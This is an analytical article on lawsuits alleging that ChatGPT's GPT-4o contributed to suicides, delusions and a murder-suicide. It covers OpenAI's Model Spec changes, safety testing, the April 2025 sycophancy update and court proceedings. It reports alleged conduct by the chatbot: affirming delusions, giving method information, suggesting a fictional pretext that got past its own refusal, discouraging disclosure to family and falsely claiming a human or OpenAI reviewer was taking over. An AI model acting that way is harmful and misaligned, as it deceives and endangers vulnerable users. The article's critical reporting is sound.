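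The lawyers also call this explanation a distraction and say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning at all, even in a first exchange. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. To fix safeguards that weaken in long conversations, OpenAI would need to train and test the model better on such conversations. If the warnings were missing from the start, the fault may lie in the instructions OpenAI gave the model.

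### The alleged changes to the rules

The amended complaint's main new claim is about those instructions. The family's lawyers allege that until May 2024, OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. They say the company then told it to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 replaced its ban on self-harm content with advice to take care. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told TIME that this was an "intentional decision" to put engagement first. The published instructions support part of this account.

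The refusal rule comes from OpenAI guidelines dated July 2022. The passage the lawyers reproduce covers users who request "inappropriate content", including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. The assistant was to refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that." TIME and the lawyers both read this as an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm outright.

That reading goes further than the text supports. A request for a method clearly falls under the rule, but a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless has not asked for content that promotes self-harm. OpenAI also says it began training its models to give supportive replies in early 2023. If so, it had moved away from flat refusals more than a year before the date the lawyers give.

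The lawyers are right that OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the Model Spec, said an assistant discussing mental health "should not change or quit the conversation". They argue that this line made engagement the "primary directive" and put the ban on encouraging self-harm second.

The draft instead ranks the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm above the line about staying. OpenAI divided its instructions into rules, which developers and users cannot override, and defaults, which they can. "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm" is a rule, and the example beneath it shows the assistant refusing to discuss methods. The line about staying is a default, and OpenAI followed it with a reminder of the rule. In one of the weaker sample answers under the default, the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. So the line was probably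 meant to stop the chatbot from brushing off someone in distress, and the chatbot still had to refuse dangerous requests.

The date of any change in ChatGPT's behaviour is also doubtful. OpenAI published the draft Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o. The draft said that OpenAI had not yet used the Spec in its current form, although parts came from documentation it had already used in training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* also describes the draft as combining existing documentation with newer work.

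OpenAI (2025) published the revision at the centre of the lawyers' case on 12 February, two months before Adam died. The lawyers are right that its list of disallowed content omits self-harm, which appears in a later section called "Take extra care in risky situations". But that section includes the heading "Do not encourage self-harm", followed by the same ban in the same words. OpenAI gave the ban platform-level authority, the highest level, which developers and users cannot override. The section also forbids helping someone build a bomb, so a topic's placement there hardly suggests that OpenAI had become relaxed about it.

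*News Alert* is therefore misleading when it says OpenAI "downgraded" the ban. The lawyers are more careful in the amended complaint, where they acknowledge that the ban was still there and argue that OpenAI knew it did not work.

One change did go in the direction the plaintiffs describe. OpenAI had told the model that it "should not change or quit the conversation", and later changed "should not" to "should never". OpenAI also asked the model to validate the user's feelings more, but gave this guidance only user-level authority, well below that of the ban. In the same passage, it told the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior".

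If the lawyers have quoted the chats accurately, several replies to Adam broke OpenAI's rules at the time. ChatGPT gave him information about methods, treated his plans as reasonable and discouraged him from telling his family. This looks more like a model failing to follow its instructions than a company permitting such replies. That is a weak defence for OpenAI, since a company can be at fault for selling a product that does not meet its own standards.

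The family has a better argument about gaps in OpenAI's rules. Their lawyers say ChatGPT first resisted a question about a method, then answered after Adam said he was working on a fictional character. They allege that ChatGPT had suggested fiction as a possible reason for asking. They blame OpenAI's instructions to assume good intentions and not to ask users to clarify their intent. In the February 2025 Spec, the ban on asking about intent appears under illicit behaviour, so it may not have applied to self-harm. But OpenAI's two passages on suicide give no guidance on what to do when a person who has already described suicidal thoughts offers an innocent reason for a dangerous question.

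In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries to address this problem. They carry earlier signs of danger into new conversations, and OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT to respond to those signs by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting something safer. Specialists in suicide prevention and forensic psychology advised the company on when to create a summary and how long the model should use it.

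The lawyers also point to the rise in Adam's use after February. In January he had a few dozen chats a day, 1.6% of them with self-harm language. By April he had 300 a day, 17% of them with such language. This alarming rise doesn't show that the new Spec was the cause. Adam's condition was getting worse, which would also have increased his use, and no public evidence shows that the version of ChatGPT he used changed on 12 February.

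### Should a chatbot end the conversation?

The family's lawyers want OpenAI to restore the old refusal rule. Before the suit began, a member of OpenAI's safety team said the company had dropped such an approach because users who discuss suicide find it jarring to be cut off, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The company had instead trained ChatGPT to continue the conversation, and it was supposed to direct these users to helplines as it did so.

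Crisis counsellors have similar reasons for keeping a caller on the line. A person who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel rejected again if the conversation ends suddenly, and it may be their only contact that night. But a counsellor also uses that time to judge the danger and can send for help if it is urgent. In early 2025 ChatGPT had no way to bring in anyone else.

Some clinicians disagreed with OpenAI's approach. Edelson PC cites an open letter of 17 September 2025 in which a group of them asked for an immediate, standard response to any mention of suicidal thoughts. Under their proposal, ChatGPT would tell the user that it is not human, that it cannot give the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or call the 988 crisis line.

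This proposal conflicts with the February 2025 Spec more directly than the lawyers point out. In one of the Spec's examples, a user says he might kill himself. OpenAI classed it as a violation to begin the reply with "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and then give a crisis line. It preferred an answer that acknowledged the user's feelings before giving the same kind of information. The disagreement is partly about tone and partly about whether a chatbot should present itself as a source of emotional support at all.

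As the lawyers quote it, the letter contains no request for ChatGPT to end the conversation, so it gives only limited support to the old refusal rule. Ending a chat would achieve little on its own, because the user can open a new one in seconds. A chatbot can keep talking to someone and still refuse every time to discuss suicide methods, which is roughly what OpenAI's rules already required and what ChatGPT allegedly failed to do.

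In the months after the suit, OpenAI did not restore a rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide with any user. The October 2025 edition of the Spec listed preventing serious harm to users among OpenAI's general goals, but the Raines' lawyers complained that month that the company had not brought back the refusal rule. *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* (Gülen, 2025) reported that OpenAI added guidance in December for users aged 13 to 17, which tightened the rules for teenagers. The company later also tightened them for people with earlier signs of danger.

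### OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and said that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI's best-known argument is that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death* reports the family's claim that ChatGPT used the word "suicide" more than 1,200 times and pointed Adam to the 988 line in only 20% of those exchanges. Taken literally, that is about 240 referrals, more than OpenAI claimed, so the two sides are probably counting different things.

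The 100 referrals only partly help OpenAI. They are evidence that one safeguard often worked, and a jury may give the company credit for that. But they also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs of danger. By the hundredth, it should have been clear that another referral was unlikely to be enough.

OpenAI also said that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dating from several years before he used it. The family's own filing supports this by quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This history makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but the chatbot could still have contributed to it. The safeguards were meant to protect users with such a history.

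Carrier Management (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT in the days and weeks before he died that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them. The lawyers quote a similar account, in which he had tried to let his mother see an injury and she did not comment. OpenAI appears to suggest that others missed the signs too, but the people around Adam did not have his chat history. If he was dropping hints that they failed to understand, an explicit warning would have been even more useful.

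OpenAI said that Adam broke its terms of use by using ChatGPT while under 18 and by using it for suicide or self-harm, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The terms also state that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk" and should not rely on it as their only source of facts. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI also claims Adam broke another term by bypassing its safeguards.

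This is the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. OpenAI writes rules for users aged 13 to 17, so it expects teenagers to use the product. The family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age as 16. If they are right, OpenAI had the information it needed to treat him as a minor, though the part of the system that applied protections for minors may never have used it. American law also generally lets minors back out of contracts. And it would be strange for OpenAI to enforce a ban on discussing suicide against people it says it wants to help.

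OpenAI's argument that Adam got round its safeguards is stronger. A company can't be expected to anticipate every trick, and Adam did give a false reason for at least one dangerous question. But the trick was simple, and if ChatGPT suggested it, as the family's lawyers allege, OpenAI will find it harder to blame him.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the family's original complaint included "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public, and said it did so because they were sensitive. In an update on 17 December, it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that the court would make the final decision.

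The objection about missing context is fair, but the family is willing to open more of the record, so that context is less likely to change the case substantially. Some of the quoted replies, including the one urging Adam not to let anyone find out, would also be hard to excuse in any context.

Edelson called OpenAI's answer "disturbing". He said the company had ignored the family's main evidence, including their claims about how GPT-4o reached the market, and was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was built to work. TIME's account of the case suggests the family still has to show that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them. The published rules won't be enough to show that, so the lawyers will need internal messages or test results from before April 2025.

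### Parental alerts and trusted contacts

When the Raines sued, OpenAI had not announced any way to alert people in a suicidal user's life. In its post that day, OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls. It was also exploring one-click messages to friends or relatives, and an option for users to let ChatGPT contact a chosen person in severe cases. Teenagers might also be able to name such a person, with their parents' oversight.

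OpenAI released parental controls first, at the end of September 2025, about five weeks after the suit was filed. Besides the alerts about acute distress, they let a parent limit how a teenager with a linked account uses ChatGPT.

Edelson PC calls OpenAI's parental controls superficial. The lawyers cite a *Washington Post* reporter who got past them in minutes, and they object that parents have to find the controls and switch them on. Both criticisms seem right. The lawyers also say the system does not alert parents when a child discusses self-harm, which conflicts with OpenAI's description. They may mean that an ordinary mention would not trigger an alert, since the company reserves alerts for acute distress.

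That choice involves a trade-off, because alerting parents to every mention of self-harm would produce many false alarms and lead some teenagers to stop confiding in anyone, including the chatbot. An alert to a parent could also harm teenagers who are unsafe at home. A teacher or an aunt might be a better contact for them, so letting teenagers choose someone was a good idea.

In May 2026, OpenAI launched trusted contacts for adults, a feature close to what it had described in August 2025. The change is significant because OpenAI staff now assess some self-harm conversations, a step missing from the earlier description. The feature also avoids much of the privacy problem, because users agree to it in advance and the notice sent to their contact does not include the chat.

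There is little evidence about how well either system performs. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many parents have linked accounts, how many alerts it has sent, how many of those were justified or how often the systems missed a crisis. It has published more about the model's replies. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o, but it did not give GPT-4o's rate. In October it added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future models.

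Parental alerts might have helped Adam. By April his account was allegedly producing more than twenty flags a week, and he had plainly described several suicide attempts, so even a cautious reviewer would have had grounds to contact his parents. But the alert goes out only if a parent has already linked the accounts. According to the Raines' lawyers, they discovered what their son was telling ChatGPT only after he died, and parents who think of ChatGPT only as a homework tool have little reason to link accounts.

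## The coordinated ChatGPT suits: how GPT-4o was tested before release

Like the Raines, the plaintiffs in seven other suits against OpenAI need its internal test results. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Megan Garcia against Character.AI, filed these suits in California on 6 November 2025. All seven allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, without reasonable safety testing.

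The lawyers summarised the suits in a petition to have one judge handle them together with the Raines' case. The petition is attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

| Person | Age | Who sued | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | His parents | Suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | His father | Suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 (32 elsewhere in the petition) | His mother | Suicide |
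| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | His wife, Kate Fox | Suicide |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Herself | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Himself | Delusions |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Himself | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |

Only Lacey was a minor, so even a perfect age check would have made no difference to the other six. Not all of the cases involve suicide. Irwin came to believe he had a theory allowing faster-than-light travel, and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025).

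### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin had recently finished a master's degree in Texas when he died in July 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT grew more intimate with him after OpenAI moved it to GPT-4o, and encouraged him to keep his distance from his family.

The complaint alleges that his last conversation lasted more than four hours, according to McGuireWoods's summary. CNN reviewed the messages and reported in November 2025 that he stated his intention plainly and repeatedly, that ChatGPT mostly affirmed him, and that it gave him a crisis line number only near the end.

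The parents also allege that ChatGPT told him a human was taking over the conversation. ChatGPT had no such function. Such a claim is arguably worse than offering no help, because a person in danger may wait for someone who is not coming. In testing, a grader who saw only that reply and did not know the handover was fictional would probably mark it as excellent.

Shamblin was an adult, so OpenAI had no parent to alert, and its privacy argument is stronger here than in Adam Raine's case. The trusted-contact feature that OpenAI added in 2026 would have helped only if he had named someone beforehand. Protecting him therefore depended more on the model's replies, and so on how OpenAI tested them.

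OpenAI called the November cases heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. It gave much the same answer to a different suit in April 2026, adding that it works closely with mental health clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why that training allegedly failed for four hours in July 2025.

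### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario, Canada, had no history of mental illness, according to the *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) filed on his behalf. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis that caused severe financial, reputational and emotional harm.

Much of the detail comes from an August 2025 *New York Times* investigation, for which Brooks shared his transcript. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, its replies convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to government agencies to warn them.

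Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real. Each time, it reassured him. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which had not seen those conversations, and it replied that the theory was almost certainly false.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcript with classifiers that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built to study how people use ChatGPT emotionally. In a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was special. These are automated judgements of one conversation, but the classifiers existed before it began, and OpenAI could have run them on its users' conversations.

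Adler also found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it could not do either. In two unrelated conversations within about three months, the model allegedly invented an escalation when the user most needed a real one. That looks like a general fault, which a tester could have looked for by asking the model to get help and checking whether anything happened.

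Brooks may find it harder to win than the bereaved families, because he suffered no obvious physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a ruling in which a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against an online platform because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. The ruling does not bind a California judge, but OpenAI's lawyers will presumably make a similar argument.

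### One week of testing

Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team" and rushed GPT-4o to market after squeezing months of safety testing into one week. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that months of testing were squeezed into a week. The alleged motive is competition. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference.

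In July 2024, more than a year before the first of these suits, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had fitted one set of safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. A member of the team responsible confirmed this to the newspaper, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitting that the schedule was squeezed and that this was not the best way to work. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The lawyers often quote an insider's complaint from the article that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party" before knowing whether the model was safe.

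But the Preparedness team used that week to test whether GPT-4o could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. It was not measuring how GPT-4o talks to a suicidal person over four hours. Even with three months, the team would probably have learned nothing that could have helped Shamblin or Brooks.

Other testing took longer. The GPT-4o system card, which OpenAI published in August 2024, describes how more than 100 outside testers tried to make the model misbehave. They started in early March, about ten weeks before the launch, and continued until late June, partly because OpenAI released the new voice features later than the text model. Their tests covered self-harm, among other subjects. Some early testing used single exchanges, and later rounds used longer conversations.

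The card therefore contradicts the broadest version of the allegation, that OpenAI did all its safety testing in a week or used only single prompts. But it doesn't clear the company, because it includes no score for how GPT-4o handles a suicidal or deluded user over a long conversation. Outside testers looking for faults can find a problem, but someone has to measure how often it occurs.

OpenAI did notice a related danger during early testing, when some people wrote to the model as though they had formed a bond with it. The system card said that these cases appeared harmless but that the effects over longer periods needed more study. It also warned that users might come to need less human company. This is useful evidence for the plaintiffs because it shows that by August 2024 the company had identified emotional dependence as a risk of this model. But the passage is mostly about voice, and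 planning to study a risk is quite different from knowing about a defect.

The evidence that Altman overruled anybody is much thinner. In the Carrier complaint, the lawyers quote a warning from Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling far more capable future systems, that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They also quote Altman's reply that OpenAI had more to do, then write that OpenAI "did not do what Altman promised" and instead rushed GPT-4o out. But Leike posted his warning on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch, so the launch could not have broken a promise Altman made in reply. Leike's criticism may still fairly describe the company that spring, but to prove the claim about Altman, the lawyers will need messages or testimony from people who asked for more time.

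### Why a model can pass short tests and fail in long conversations

Part of the explanation is that rare failures become likely over enough messages. Suppose a model replies safely to 99.5% of dangerous messages. A tester who sends it 100 separate prompts will most likely see one failure or none, and may well be satisfied. If replies are independent, a user who sends 300 such messages over several weeks has about a 78% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

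In practice, each reply depends on the earlier ones, which makes matters worse. A language model writes each reply by continuing the whole conversation so far, including its own replies, or as much of it as the system can take in. If a user's first message is "Am I imagining all this?", the model has no earlier replies to be consistent with and will probably give a sensible answer. But if the user asks after two weeks in which the model has called their theory historic several hundred times, the most consistent continuation is to call it historic again.

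The *New York Times* reporters tested something close to this. They gave Gemini and another rival chatbot parts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT to continue. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, although Gemini had been sceptical when Brooks consulted it without that history. The test was informal and used only one transcript, but it suggests that much of the problem came from the accumulated conversation, and that GPT-4o was not the only model vulnerable to it.

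Figures that OpenAI published in August 2025, which the Raines' lawyers cite, support the same conclusion. GPT-4o responded acceptably every time on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but only about three-quarters of the time on a newer set of tests that included multi-turn conversations. OpenAI had also chosen harder cases for the newer set, so conversation length can't account for the whole gap. Still, a perfect score on the old test was clearly a poor predictor of how the model would behave on the new one.

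Multi-turn tests are more expensive and harder to design. Someone has to write or simulate the user's side of the conversation, and a simulated user may give up sooner than a real one or fail to become attached to the chatbot. Testers also have to decide what counts as failure when no single reply is shocking but the conversation as a whole moves in a harmful direction. These difficulties explain why companies began with single prompts, but they are a weaker excuse when the product has a memory and OpenAI expected people to use it for months.

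### The April 2025 update

The eight cases in the petition, which include the Raines', all involve harm in or after April 2025, almost a year after the disputed week. The lawyers write that every plaintiff used "the same version" of ChatGPT, which is doubtful because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between its launch and the end of April 2025. A model can be safe at release and become dangerous in an update, so the tests on those updates may matter more to these plaintiffs than anything OpenAI did in May 2024.

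OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. On 2 May the company published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which describes its testing of the update in unusual detail.

The fault came from training. When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. These scores, or reward signals, come from several sources, and for this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It also found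 that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who talk to a model at length before release, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

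The mistake was more understandable than it looks in hindsight. Testers often dislike a change in tone, and a company that stopped every release over a vague feeling would release very little. The greater failing was that OpenAI knew about the risk but had no measure of it, so the testers had no evidence to support their unease.

OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them clearly. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an early trial to users willing to give feedback. The company admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

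The post-mortem is good evidence because OpenAI was describing its own errors. It is useful for the plaintiffs' negligence claim, but less so for showing what caused any one person's harm. The update was fully in use for only a few days. Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released it, and Brooks began his conversation about pi after the company had withdrawn it. If Adler's figures are representative of that conversation, the version OpenAI restored still agreed with users very readily.

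### Later reporting and the end of GPT-4o

In November 2025 the *New York Times* published an account of the same decision based on interviews with current and former employees. It reported that OpenAI had compared several candidates for the April update, and that users of the one it chose were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the model's manner had warned that this candidate was too eager to please.

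OpenAI's post-mortem mentions that users who tested the update liked it, but not that they returned more often. A jury may be more forgiving of a company that gave people the version they preferred than of one whose staff chose it because it brought users back. Daily return is an ambiguous measure because people also return to products they find useful. Internal messages about why OpenAI picked that version would be stronger evidence than the return rate.

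When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users objected so strongly that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. The plaintiffs see this reaction as evidence of the dependence they allege. It also shows why OpenAI hesitated to withdraw the model, since the Character.AI cases suggest that abruptly taking away a companion may also put users at risk.

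OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It cited improvements in newer models and low demand, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. With ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, that could still have been several hundred thousand people. OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure.

### Section 230

OpenAI may be able to avoid a trial about any of this. It invoked Section 230 in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. That defence covers only information that someone else provided.

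The dispute is over who provides a chatbot's reply. OpenAI can argue that the user contributes much of it by choosing the subject and writing the prompts, and that the model draws on text other people wrote. On this view, ChatGPT resembles a search engine, which rearranges other people's material in response to a query.

The plaintiffs have the stronger argument. Congress defined an information provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. OpenAI's system, not Shamblin, produced the sentences ChatGPT sent him. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 might not protect material an AI system generates. Altman told a Senate committee that year that he did not think the law was the right framework for AI, though neither his remark nor Gorsuch's binds a court.

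The plaintiffs also try to avoid the question by suing over design features, which Mondaq lists as humanlike design, persistent memory and features that prolong use. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in *Garcia*, though she was deciding whether the app was a product. The approach suits the testing allegation well, because releasing a model after a week of tests is OpenAI's own conduct, whoever counts as the author of the model's replies.

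If the Section 230 defence fails, the companies can still make ordinary product-liability arguments. OpenAI's main one is that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. A ruling for OpenAI on that point would end the strict liability claims but leave the negligence claims, where the quality of the testing matters most.

### Where the proceeding stands

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition for coordination after a hearing on 30 January 2026 and signed the order on 3 February. The order covered 12 cases: the eight in the petition and four filed later. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13, probably because it included a suit by Taylor Knowlton that Murphy excluded because of a problem with the notice.

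The cases remain separate suits, but the two sides can argue a shared legal point once, and an OpenAI engineer does not have to testify about the same launch in each case. The lawyers estimated in the petition that they would need to question at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and collect terabytes of records.

OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing in Connecticut. The Raines had sued more than two months before the other families in the petition, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy's order paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over, and barred any ruling before then on discovery disputes or on OpenAI's objections to the complaints. The lawyers still had to try to settle their existing discovery disputes themselves.

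Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. At a hearing in late July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, is also a defendant.

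By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits. There was still no public sign of a ruling on Section 230, an order making OpenAI hand over its test records, or a date for the first trial. Swift expects the litigation to last years.

The litigation has also spread beyond GPT-4o. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that his father believes conversations about ancient philosophy convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. According to The San Francisco Focal, the family alleges that he told ChatGPT in late March that he was suicidal, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. They also allege that on 22 April it agreed to help him schedule social media posts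 to appear after his death.

If that account is accurate, a newer model failed after OpenAI had rewritten its release process and begun estimating users' ages. Schulman will have to manage claims about several models that were tested differently. For the older cases, the plaintiffs' experts would ideally test the exact versions of GPT-4o that Shamblin, Brooks and the others used, in long conversations. They can do this only if OpenAI has kept those versions.

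## The Soelberg and Adams cases: who can see the chat logs

Experts who want to rerun an old version of GPT-4o also need the conversations to run it on. Adam Raine's parents found his chats on his devices, and Allan Brooks had his own transcript. The estate of Suzanne Adams had to start from videos her killer had posted on YouTube.

Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker. Police said he killed her and then himself in early August 2025. He had been talking to ChatGPT for months, and two lawsuits allege that it confirmed his belief that she was spying on him.

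### Two estates, two lawsuits

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court on 11 December 2025. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide. Adams never used ChatGPT, but the bank alleges that when Soelberg noticed his mother's printer blinking, ChatGPT told him it was a surveillance device. *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (Courthouse News) reports that when he said she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents, ChatGPT allegedly described this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

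Later that month Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's own estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Her legal claims are much the same, but she presents Soelberg as a victim too. Her law firm, Hagens Berman, says his mental health had been declining since 2018 and that he spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o. A jury may have little sympathy for a killer's estate, but her argument about his suicide resembles the one Zane Shamblin's parents are making.

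In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which lets a federal court do this when a state court is already hearing essentially the same dispute. OpenAI also accused the plaintiffs of "forum shopping", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

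Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, writing that the doctrine allowed him to step aside but did not require it. He doubted that the state case would settle the federal one. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that whether the model encouraged violence against Adams is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide. The failure-to-warn claim also depends on which risks OpenAI knew about or should have known about, and it may have known about the risk of suicide but not the risk of violence against others, or the reverse.

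If a state jury decides that OpenAI had no reason to expect ChatGPT to turn a user against his mother, that would badly weaken the bank's failure-to-warn claim. But Lyons's claim about the suicide could still survive, because OpenAI was already training its models to respond to suicidal users and so knew of that risk.

The two deaths also call for different safeguards. A warning inside the app might have reached Soelberg but could not have reached Adams. To protect her, OpenAI would have needed ChatGPT to challenge his delusions or alert someone outside the conversation. OpenAI had described human review only for planned harm to others, so it matters a great deal whether Soelberg ever told ChatGPT that he meant to hurt his mother. Collins and colleagues report that the chats he made public contain no discussion of killing her or himself.

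Hagens Berman lists Seeborg's decision as the denial of a motion to dismiss, which may make it sound more like the *Garcia* ruling than it is. Seeborg decided only that the federal court would hear the case, not whether the claims were legally sound.

His decision did give the plaintiffs a second way to seek OpenAI's records. In the state court, the February order coordinating the ChatGPT cases had temporarily stopped the bank from asking a judge to enforce its requests for evidence, but that order did not apply to Lyons.

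### The missing chats

Soelberg posted several hours of video of himself scrolling through his conversations with ChatGPT. The videos are useful evidence because he made them before anybody was planning a lawsuit, but he chose what to film. If ChatGPT sometimes told him to see a doctor, he had little reason to show it. The bank alleges that the chatbot never suggested he speak to a mental health professional. Extracts can't prove that, but the full chat history could confirm or refute it.

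The bank says OpenAI refused to provide that history. TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement. It is unclear who signed that agreement or why it would bind Adams's executor. OpenAI's public statement about the suit did not address this.

There is a reasonable argument for refusing the bank, because it represents Adams and the account belonged to Soelberg. A company that gave a user's private conversations to anyone who claimed the user had harmed them would soon be giving them to angry neighbours and former spouses. Lyons has a better claim to the account because she represents Soelberg.

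But OpenAI relied on Adam Raine's full chat history in its defence and complained that his family had quoted selectively. Adams's executor can hardly avoid quoting selectively too if the company withholds the rest of the logs. This is a particular problem in cases of violence against other people, because the victim is usually not the account holder.

### What a family can export

The messages are only part of what OpenAI holds or may hold. Its own descriptions of its safeguards suggest at least these kinds of record:

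| Record | What it could show | Available without a lawsuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | What the user and ChatGPT wrote, and when | Yes, for someone who can get into the account |
| Memory entries | What ChatGPT carried over from earlier conversations | Partly, through the account's settings |
| Model version | Which update of a model wrote each reply | Usually only a general name, such as GPT-4o |
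| Classifier scores and flags | Whether an automated system detected danger | No |
| Reviewers' notes | Whether a person looked, and what they decided | No |

A family can therefore learn a lot about what ChatGPT wrote, but needs discovery to find out what OpenAI noticed. For example, outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI's systems produced the Raines' flag counts at the time of the chats. It is also not public whether OpenAI keeps every classifier score or only those high enough to raise a flag.

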